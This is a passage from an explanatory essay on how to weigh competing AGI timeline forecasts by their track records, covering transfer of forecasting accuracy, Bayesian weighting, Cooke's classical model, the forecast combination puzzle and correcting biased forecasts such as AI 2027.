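| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | 12% |
| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 | 23% |

The nuclear specialists clearly did better than the others. At 10 and 25 years they also beat two simple rules by wide margins, one that always predicted no change and one that used the true rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance. Errors grew with the time span on both subjects, but 2.5 times as fast on borders, where specialists had no edge over the others at short or long range. So a short-range lead within a subject may be a fair sign of a long-range one.

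The evidence for this is thin, though. Only three countries changed their nuclear status: India and Pakistan in 1998, and North Korea in 2006. The researchers had asked about Pakistan and North Korea in both years, so three events count as five among 42 cases, and each country appears again at every time span. The specialists' lead looks overwhelming when treated as 126 separate comparisons, but it may largely reflect their having taken two or three countries more seriously. Tetlock and colleagues also calculated that the lead would have widened if Iran had acquired a bomb before 2022 and disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. They mention the small samples, along with rushed answers and a scale that allowed only steps of ten percentage points. About 65% of all forecasts were zero.

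Long forecasts also require combining yearly probabilities, a skill that short forecasts hardly test. Someone who sees a 1% chance of nuclear war every year, and treats the years as independent, should give it a 63% chance over a century. Tetlock and colleagues warn that people may instead add the yearly figures and reach 100%, or average them and stay at 1%. People could make the same mistakes when turning a yearly chance of AGI into a date. A steady 3% chance a year implies a 50% chance within about 23 years, and 5% a year shortens that to about 14. Someone who is very good at forecasting next year's benchmark scores could still get this conversion badly wrong.

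Borders and nuclear arsenals had changed before, so a specialist in 1997 had some idea how often to expect such changes, but AGI has no comparable history. People with short timelines would add that AGI isn't a slow-moving variable. If they are right, the best long-range evidence available comes from questions that don't resemble the arrival of AGI.

### Subject

Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly by forecasting politics and economics. When the XPT ended, Hadshar saw only limited evidence that their accuracy extended to technical subjects such as AI, to long-range forecasts, or to events unlike those they had practiced on.

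The XPT's superforecasters did worse than its experts on AI and better on climate technology. Epoch AI also mentions a study in which superforecasters and biology experts both drastically underestimated how much language models would increase what people can do in biology. These results are mixed and cover only a handful of questions, so they don't show whether superforecasters are good or bad judges of technology in general.

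In October 2026, a team of psychologists led by Michael Gilead at Tel Aviv University published the largest comparison across subjects in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They collected about a million resolved questions and contracts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, covering 12 subjects and time spans from hours to years. According to the abstract, which Tabarrok (2026) quotes in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, events that the crowd gave a certain probability happened about that often, across the platforms and in many subjects.

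Blizovsky (2026), in a Hebrew article titled *Tel Aviv University Study*, reports that the crowds consistently overestimated the chance of events in military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated it in elections. The error on technology is the opposite of the usual one on AI benchmarks, where forecasters expected too little progress. Prieto found a similar split among the Metaculus AI questions when he sorted them by category. Someone who was right to expect less than the crowd on technology in general might therefore have been wrong to do so on AI scores.

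The study is also less useful for choosing between camps than its size suggests. Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, argues that calibration is a poor standard because a perfectly calibrated market can still be uninformative. More importantly here, the researchers scored crowds, not individuals, so their data can't show whether a person who forecasts well on one subject does well on another. AGI is also a single event. The preprint, *The knowability of the future*, concluded that the future may be "statistically knowable earlier and more broadly than often assumed", but the published abstract is more cautious and adds that the platforms don't provide certainty about individual events.

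### Kind of outcome

AI's benchmark scores can be a poor guide to its real-world effects, even within the same subject and year. In 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in large open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. Economists it consulted expected AI to cut the time needed by 39%, machine-learning experts expected 38%, and the programmers expected 24%. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards still believed it had cut their time by about 20%.

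The AI Digest's respondents, by contrast, were only about seven points too high on SWE-bench Verified, the main coding benchmark, at the end of the same year. They came close on the benchmark even though experts got the direction wrong on the job it imitates.

The trial's results quickly became outdated. In February 2026, METR reported on a follow-up in which AI cut task time by an estimated 18% for programmers from the first trial and 4% for new recruits. Both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR thought they were unreliable and probably too low, because many programmers now refused to submit tasks they might have to do without AI. The experts' 2025 forecasts look more premature than wrong about the direction of change, although 18% is still about half the reduction they had predicted.

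Forecasts of revenue, by contrast, were too low. The leading AI companies' revenue grew almost fivefold in 2025, to nearly twice what respondents to the AI Digest's survey had expected. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who said that models were getting more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports his view, except on revenue, which grew faster than either side had expected.

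Revenue is relevant because Erdil used a revenue trend, Nvidia's sales, to estimate the distance. OpenAI and Anthropic had reached $100 billion a year by July 2026, which is half of one percent of the same $20 trillion wage bill for remote work. Reaching the full sum would take between seven and eight more doublings, or roughly seven and a half years at one doubling a year and three and a half years if revenue kept growing as fast as it did in 2025. Erdil expects growth to slow well before revenue reaches that level. People with short timelines will focus on the growth rate, while those with long timelines will focus on how small the share still is.

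Revenue may not measure usefulness at all. In April 2025, Erdil calculated that the industry's revenue per high-end chip had stayed at around $10,000 a year since ChatGPT came out, even though the models had improved enormously. Revenue had grown because companies were running more chips. METR's trial raises a different worry, since programmers who believe a tool saves them 20% of their time will keep paying for it even if it slows them down. This is less of a worry the longer the spending continues, because companies that buy AI for years have many chances to notice if it doesn't help. The chip figure is harder to dismiss, but it is more relevant to how much hardware AGI would need than to when AGI will arrive.

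Productivity trials and revenue are better evidence of how far away AGI is than benchmark scores are, but forecasters erred in opposite directions on the two. A camp that forecast one of them well hasn't shown that it understands real-world effects in general.

### How far a record on pace should count

One argument for transfer is that forecasters get the time left until AGI by dividing the remaining distance by the pace of progress. A group that was wrong about the pace therefore deserves less trust on everything it calculated from it. In 2022, the XPT's superforecasters thought AI would take 38 years to pass the four tests. If they were right about the distance but assumed half the true pace, it will take 19 years, and their date should have been 2041.

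Both estimates may also have a common cause. Someone who habitually expects little change will tend to put the pace too low and the distance too high. Among the AI Digest's respondents, those who expected AGI sooner also forecast higher benchmark scores. A large underestimate of benchmark scores would then be evidence of a habit that affects the whole forecast.

This argument works well against old forecasts but less well against current ones, because forecasters can correct a mistaken estimate of the pace of progress as soon as results come in. Steinhardt did so within a year, and Todd did by the end of 2025. Someone who in late 2026 has seen all the benchmark results and still forecasts AGI in 2050 presumably does so because they think current systems are far from AGI.

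The case against transfer is that AGI has not arrived, so the only forecasts of its arrival that have resolved are those that predicted it by a date now past, and all of them were wrong. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Even when long-range forecasts do come due, they are often hard to grade. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that has studied them, says that vague wording can make a forecast impossible to judge and that this problem is often worse over long spans. One forecast it cites, made in 1980, is easy to grade. It put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. Whether an AI counts as AGI will be much harder to settle, and the camps may well disagree about it.

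However, some smaller forecasts of how far AI still had to go have resolved. Radiologists kept their jobs after AI learned to read many kinds of scan, so Hinton underestimated how far reading scans was from doing a radiologist's whole job. Simon's generation similarly underestimated how far playing chess was from intelligence. These cases favor the long-timeline camp.

Other past questions favor the short-timeline camp. The researchers Grace surveyed in 2022 expected AI to take about a decade to give good answers to questions with no definite answer. ChatGPT did it three months after the survey closed. The pace of AI can't have changed much in three months, so the researchers must have overestimated how much further it had to go.

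### A checklist for setting the discount

One way to discount a camp's past lead is to raise the likelihood ratio to a power between 0 and 1, depending on how much of the lead should carry over to the AGI question. If a camp leads by 3 to 1, a power of 1 preserves that lead, 0.5 reduces it to 1.7 to 1, 0.25 reduces it to 1.3 to 1, and 0 leaves the camps level. No study establishes the right power, so it has to come from judgment about the particular record.

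1. Check whether the questions tested the pace or the distance. If they were all about benchmarks, and the camps now agree about the pace, very little of the lead should survive.
2. Compare the time spans. A lead on questions that resolved within a year or two should shrink a lot before it counts toward a date 20 years away, and somewhat less for a date in 2028.
3. Look at the subject. A superforecaster's record on elections and wars deserves a much heavier discount than a record on AI.
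4. See whether the lead holds on real-world outcomes such as productivity, adoption and revenue. A lead that appears only on benchmarks is weaker evidence, and so is one that rests on revenue alone.
5. Find out whether the losing side has since changed its forecasts. A mistake that people have corrected says less about their current date.
6. Name the milestone. RE-Bench resembles AI research far more closely than it resembles the whole economy, so the same record might keep half its force for a "superhuman AI researcher" and a quarter or less for AI that can replace nearly all workers.
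7. Settle on a power before finding out which camp is ahead, then try a higher and a lower one. If the verdict changes, the judgment about resemblance is deciding the result and the record isn't.

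## Turning a record into weights

Once a scorer has a likelihood ratio and has decided how much of it should carry over to AGI, Bayes' rule turns it into weights. The scorer starts with the odds, before considering the record, that one camp is a better guide than the other, and multiplies them by the adjusted ratio. If the camps start at even odds and the adjusted ratio favors the short-timeline camp by R to 1, that camp's weight is R/(R + 1) and the other's is 1/(R + 1). The combined forecast is the weighted average of the two camps' probabilities.

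### A worked example

This example uses invented forecasts for AGI by a certain date, 60% from the short-timeline camp and 10% from the long-timeline camp. The ratios are real and come from the XPT, where results on the four AI questions favored experts over superforecasters by 65 to 1 if the questions were independent and by 2.8 to 1 if they amounted to one question. Neither group was a timeline camp, so the ratios only illustrate the effect of leads that size.

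| Record | Ratio for the short-timeline camp | Its weight | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| No difference between the camps | 1 to 1 | 50% | 35% |
| Four questions, treated as independent | 65 to 1 | 98% | 59% |
| Four questions, treated as one | 2.8 to 1 | 74% | 47% |
| The same, with the logarithm halved for doubtful transfer | 1.7 to 1 | 63% | 41% |
| A 2.8-to-1 lead for the other camp | 1 to 2.8 | 26% | 23% |

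The AI Digest's survey, which sorted people by their own AGI dates, found no detectable difference in accuracy. That roughly supports a ratio of 1, so the combined forecast would be 35%. Halving the logarithm of the ratio to allow for doubts about transfer would not change the forecast, because the logarithm of 1 is zero.

Whatever the record, the forecast stays between 10% and 60%, and each ten points of weight move it by only five. The most important choice here is whether to count four related questions as four or as one, which moves the forecast by 12 points. Reaching 50% takes a 4-to-1 ratio in favor of the short-timeline camp, so someone who would act only if AGI were more likely than not would act on the 65-to-1 ratio but on none of the others.

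Used this way, Bayes' rule assumes that one camp or the other is right. If neither is, the weights can swing on very little evidence. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, imagine two experts forecasting a coin, one giving heads an 80% chance and the other 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts have equal weights and the combined forecast is 50%. Leaving out a single tail changes the weights to 4 to 1 and raises the forecast to 68%. If the coin is fair, both experts are wrong. The timeline dispute may be similar, since AGI could easily arrive between the camps' dates.

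### Averaging probabilities, odds or dates

The example averages probabilities, which fits the assumption that one camp is right. *Combining Forecasts* (Wallis, 2011) discusses the main alternative, logarithmic pooling, which for a yes-or-no event means averaging the logarithms of the odds. Its advantage is that if both camps revise their forecasts on the same new evidence, pooling before the revision gives the same answer as pooling afterwards. Averaging probabilities with fixed weights doesn't guarantee this.

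Logarithmic pooling gives more influence to the more extreme forecast, the 10% in this example. It yields 29% instead of 35% with equal weights, and 43% instead of 47% with a 2.8-to-1 lead. The choice of average can therefore change the result about as much as doubts about transfer do.

It's safer to average the two camps' probabilities of AGI by each year than to average their dates. Suppose the short-timeline camp's 90% range for AGI runs from 2027 to 2033 and the long-timeline camp's runs from 2039 to 2069. Averaging the ends gives 2033 to 2051, which leaves out nearly every year that the first camp thinks likely and the last 18 years of the second camp's range. That range implies more confidence than the disagreement or the evidence justifies. In 18 of 33 expert panels that Colson and Cooke discuss, ranges averaged this way failed a test of accuracy at the 5% level.

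### Cooke's classical model

Likelihood ratios compare the camps with each other. Roger Cooke, a specialist in risk analysis, developed a method that scores each expert against known answers instead. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) report that it helped guide decisions during the long volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, and that others have used it for public health, aviation safety and earthquake resistance. Cooke calls it the classical model. It works like this:

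1. Experts give ranges for the quantities that decision-makers care about, typically as 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. They do the same for about ten test questions from their own field, whose answers they don't know but the analyst does or soon will.
2. The analyst scores each expert's statistical accuracy, which is roughly the chance of seeing answers at least this far out of line with the expert's ranges if those ranges were accurate.
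3. The analyst also scores how informative the ranges are, so that narrow ranges earn more than wide ones.
4. Multiplying the two scores gives the expert's weight. Experts whose accuracy falls below a threshold get no weight at all, and the analyst sets the threshold where the combined forecast scores best.

Suppose an expert gives 90% ranges for ten independent quantities. If three answers fall outside, the expert may just have been unlucky, since an accurate expert would miss at least three about 7% of the time. An accurate expert would miss at least seven only about once in 110,000 tries. Accuracy scores often differ by factors of thousands within a panel, while informativeness usually differs by much less, so narrow ranges can't make up for bad misses.

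The method would suit AI forecasters who give ranges, as the AI Digest's respondents did. But that survey had only five benchmarks, while Colson and Cooke's panels answered between seven and 17 test questions. The accuracy score also treats the questions as independent, so if a forecaster's 90% ranges missed on four benchmarks, that would count as a 1-in-10,000 event. If one surprise about language models caused all four misses, the chance would be closer to 1 in 10, and the threshold could exclude someone for one mistake.

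### Evidence for weighting by performance

Colson and Cooke tested the model on 33 professional studies from between 2006 and early 2015. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 32 of them when they scored the combined forecasts on the same test questions they had used to set the weights. That test is easy to pass because the weights already reflected the answers.

They then set the weights using 80% of each study's test questions and scored the result on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weighting still beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about once in 1,000 tries if the two methods were equally good. But its combined score was typically only about 1.4 times that of equal weighting on the held-out questions, down from 3.4 times on the original ones.

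Performance weighting's advantage came from narrower ranges. It was about twice as informative as equal weighting, but its accuracy score on held-out questions was only about 75% as high. That trade-off is good when decision-makers need a precise estimate, but less attractive for AGI, where a precise date that turns out wrong could do more harm than a wide range.

Cooke invented the model, and this comparison used the model's own scoring system to pick the winner. But performance weighting also did well on a simpler measure in an earlier analysis by other researchers, where its median was closer to the true answer than equal weighting's in 74% of 75 million held-out predictions.

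Other tests were less favorable to performance weighting. One analysis of 40 older studies removed a single question at a time, predicted it from the rest, and found no significant difference. Colson and Cooke object that this procedure is biased against performance weighting. In the coin example, removing a tail raises the weight of the expert who expects heads, and the analyst then scores the combination on the missing tail. Colson and Cooke have a good point, but even under their own procedure, performance weighting lost at every split size in one study, on San Diego.

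### Why simple averages are hard to beat

People who combine economic forecasts have mostly reached the opposite conclusion. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, reviewed more than 200 works and found that simple combinations often work reasonably well compared with complex ones. He describes a competition on 1,001 data series in which a simple average beat the other combination tested. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, still found simple averages hard to beat. In a more recent competition, an equal-weight combination came third on yearly data.

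Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. Equal weights are one possible set of weights, so the best set can't do worse, but nobody knows the best set. In *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Smith and Wallis (2009) argue that estimating the weights from a limited record introduces errors that can outweigh the benefit.

Suppose the best weight for the short-timeline camp is 60%. Equal weighting is then off by 10 points. A weight estimated from a short record will be right on average but typically off by 20 points, which is worse. Getting the typical error below 10 points would take more than four times as many independent questions. If the best weight were 90%, equal weighting would be off by 40 points, and even the rough estimate would be more accurate.

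*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) describes the same problem in earlier research, where estimated weights were often further from the best weights than equal weights were. However, *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) points out that random variation in the forecasts can swamp even large differences due to the weights, so the usual tests may miss a real improvement over equal weights.

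The two bodies of evidence are compatible, because skill probably varies more among the forecasters in one than in the other. Wallis notes that competing forecasts often have similar error variances, in which case the best weights are close to equal. The experts in Cooke's panels vary far more. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate, so finding the good ones matters a lot.

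The AI Digest's two halves look more like the economic forecasters, since they were about equally accurate. The XPT's experts and superforecasters were further apart in accuracy on AI, but there were too few independent questions to tell how far. Until someone has a longer record of the two camps, the combination puzzle is a good reason to keep the weights fairly close to equal.

Averaging also works best when forecasts err on opposite sides of the truth, so that the errors partly cancel. This happened on some questions about 2025 and 2026, where *AI 2027* overestimated progress on several measures and LEAP's experts underestimated it on programming problems. Both camps underestimated AI companies' revenue, and no set of weights could have fixed that.

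### Shrinking weights toward equality

A compromise is to estimate the weights and then move them part of the way back toward equality:

shrunk weight = λ × equal weight + (1 − λ) × estimated weight

The record has no effect on the weights when λ is 1 and fully determines them when λ is 0. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) chooses λ from the data, which is sensible for long economic series but hardly possible with a handful of AI questions. A scorer can instead decide in advance how many questions' worth of evidence to assign to the initial belief that the camps are equal. Wang and colleagues describe Bayesian methods of this general kind, which rely more on the record as it gets longer.

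Suppose the belief in equality counts as much as ten independent questions, and the record suggests a weight of 80% for the short-timeline camp. With n effective questions, λ is 10/(10 + n).

| Effective number of questions | λ | Shrunk weight | Combined forecast from 60% and 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 53% | 37% |
| 10 | 0.50 | 65% | 42.5% |
| 40 | 0.20 | 74% | 47% |

The figure of ten is a judgment. Someone with good reason to think the camps are equally skilled should choose a larger number, and someone with no idea how their skills compare should choose a smaller one.

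Whether a weight needs shrinking for a short record depends on how the scorer calculated it. A likelihood ratio already reflects the record's length, because a few questions usually produce a small ratio and many can produce a large one, but a weight based on average error does not. If we treat the XPT's four AI results as yes-or-no questions, the experts' average Brier score was about 0.58 and the superforecasters' about 0.82. Weighting each group in inverse proportion to its score, a common method, gives the experts 58%. Four hundred questions with the same averages would also give them 58%, although that record would be far more convincing. It therefore makes sense to shrink error-based weights when the record is short, but doing the same to a likelihood ratio would count the lack of questions twice. Doubt about whether past accuracy carries over to AI timelines is a separate reason to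 discount both kinds of weight.

Scorers can also combine Cooke's threshold with equal weighting. Wang and colleagues describe a two-step method by Diebold and Shin that drops some forecasts and then moves the remaining weights toward equality. Within each camp, a scorer could leave out people whose records are clearly poor and average the others. That would avoid claiming to know whether Kokotajlo deserves 1.3 or 1.6 times as much weight as a colleague.

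### Correcting a forecast instead of reweighting it

Weighting sets how much each camp counts, but it doesn't correct for the direction of a camp's past errors. If a camp has consistently forecast faster progress than occurred, a reader can shift its current forecasts later and keep the rest of its reasoning.

Lifland and Kokotajlo rescaled their own scenario this way. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, showed AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, which they estimated in February 2026, those intervals become about 32 and 51 months, so the same events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At the 75% pace of their July update, they would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. They also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow down, and adjusting for this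 moved their February estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

A reader can correct a slow forecast in the same way, by dividing its predicted time by how many times faster progress has been. In the invented example, suppose AI has moved at 75% of the pace the short-timeline camp predicted and at twice the pace the long-timeline camp predicted. If each camp assumes that AGI, until it arrives, has the same chance of arriving each year, the short-timeline camp's probability of AGI by the date falls from 60% to 50%, and the long-timeline camp's rises from 10% to 19%.

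| | Short-timeline camp | Long-timeline camp | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecasts | 60% | 10% | 35% |
| Corrected forecasts | 50% | 19% | 34% |

Correction hardly changes the average, but it shrinks the gap between the camps from 50 points to 31, so the choice of weights matters less. It also makes sense when both camps have erred in the same direction, as they did on revenue. It can shift both camps' forecasts, whereas reweighting can only move the average toward one of them.

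The weakness of stretching a scenario to match its past error is that this assumes the error will continue. Measured progress rose from 65% to 75% of the pace in *AI 2027* within five months. By November, AI's speed-up of AI progress looked ahead of schedule, so a reader who had stretched the scenario in February would have overcorrected on that measure. The size of the correction also depends on how the scorer averages the results. Lifland and Kokotajlo's grades for 2025 gave a pace from 58% to 84% under different averaging methods, which puts the start of the stretched scenario between about May 2027 and April 2028.

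Correcting the pace also leaves any error about the distance to AGI untouched.

In 1984, Granger and Ramanathan suggested a more formal version of this idea, which fits past outcomes to past forecasts with a constant term that can absorb a consistent bias. Clemen reports that other researchers contested the suggestion on theoretical and practical grounds. The method also needs a long record, which the timeline camps don't have, so simple stretching is probably as much as the evidence supports.

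### Forecasters who have already updated

A record shows what forecasters used to believe, but a scorer applies weights and corrections to their current forecasts. If the forecasters have already learned from their mistakes, penalizing their current forecasts for the same mistakes counts the evidence twice.

Lifland and Kokotajlo's grades show how this can happen. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s, both later than the stretched scenario's mid-2028. They had already moved their dates, partly because AI had progressed more slowly than they expected. Someone who used the 65% pace to stretch Kokotajlo's 2029 again would have arrived at about 2031, with no new evidence for the extra two years.

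The same caution applies to the long-timeline camp. LEAP's superforecasters gave a median AGI date of 2047 in the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, after they had already raised their estimates of AI's impact on society. Halving the time left because superforecasters badly underestimated AI in 2022 would move that date to about 2037, but it would ignore what they had learned since then.

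They may still not have updated enough. The same survey asked panelists to forecast METR's longest time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. Within three weeks, before the survey closed, METR had measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, with more than seven months of the year remaining. This is only one question, but it suggests that LEAP's forecasters deserve some correction for being slow, though much less than their 2022 record alone would suggest.

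The cleanest remedy is to score only the forecasts people made after changing their minds. If few of those have resolved, the scorer has to judge how much of the old error came from a mistaken belief and how much from a habit, such as always expecting little change. Only the error from habit justifies a lower weight now, because people can correct a mistaken belief quickly but may carry a habit into their next forecast.

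A scorer who corrects a camp's forecast for past misses and also lowers its weight for them counts those misses twice. In the invented example, applying the full 2.8-to-1 ratio to the corrected forecasts gives 42%. If the ratio and the correction both came from the long-timeline camp's overly slow forecasts, the ratio would need to be smaller, and the answer would be between 34% and 42%.

### When a record would justify treating the camps as non-peers

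Strictly, anyone who gives one camp 55% and the other 45% no longer treats them as peers, but this matters little in practice because it moves the example's forecast by only 2.5 points. A more useful threshold is a 90% weight on the short-timeline camp, which would bring the combined forecast to 55%, close to that camp's own 60%.

Giving one camp a weight of 90% requires a lead of 9 to 1 after all discounts. The table shows, for three powers of the transfer discount, how large the lead must be before discounting and how many independent questions it would take to build that lead.

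| Power | Lead needed before the discount | Questions needed at 2.8 to 1 each | Questions needed at 1.2 to 1 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 3 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 81 to 1 | 5 | 25 |
| 0.25 | 6,561 to 1 | 9 | 49 |

These are questions on separate subjects, and the XPT's four AI questions count as between one and two of them. A lead of 2.8 to 1 on every question would also be very large, so the last column is more realistic. Dismissing one camp would take dozens of unrelated questions on which the camps had clearly disagreed in advance, and the lead would have to hold on forecasts made after the losing camp had updated.

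The reason for giving a camp less weight must also be independent of the dispute, so the losing camp must have accepted the questions as fair. Even an 81-to-1 lead on benchmark questions wouldn't justify giving the long-timeline camp less weight if it had said beforehand that benchmarks reveal little about AGI.

An individual forecaster can also lose peer status by failing a test like Cooke's. Someone who repeatedly gives a 1% chance to events that then happen is a poor guide, whatever the other camp's record. Such a failure is easier to establish than a gap between whole camps, and an onlooker can establish it without deciding which camp is right.

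The research organization RAND, in its 2026 review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, finds no empirical basis for weighting AI researchers against superforecasters on AGI. It recommends frequent forecasting tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with organizers tracking the accuracy of machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets separately. Forecasters who do better could then get more weight, but RAND calls turning those scores into weights for long-range forecasts an open problem.

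RAND's proposal would produce better records than any now available, but like the XPT, it would group people by background rather than timeline. If the organizers also asked every participant when they expect AGI, using a single definition, they could score the two camps with almost no extra work.

Until such records exist, RAND advises governments to plan for a range of plausible scenarios instead of settling on precise probabilities. It suggests basing security measures on the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being unprepared for a dangerous capability would be much worse than preparing too early. Governments can respond to job losses as they appear, provided they have built worker support programs in advance. Neither policy depends much on whether the combined forecast is 35% or 47%, but a decision that is worthwhile only if AGI arrives by a particular date still does.
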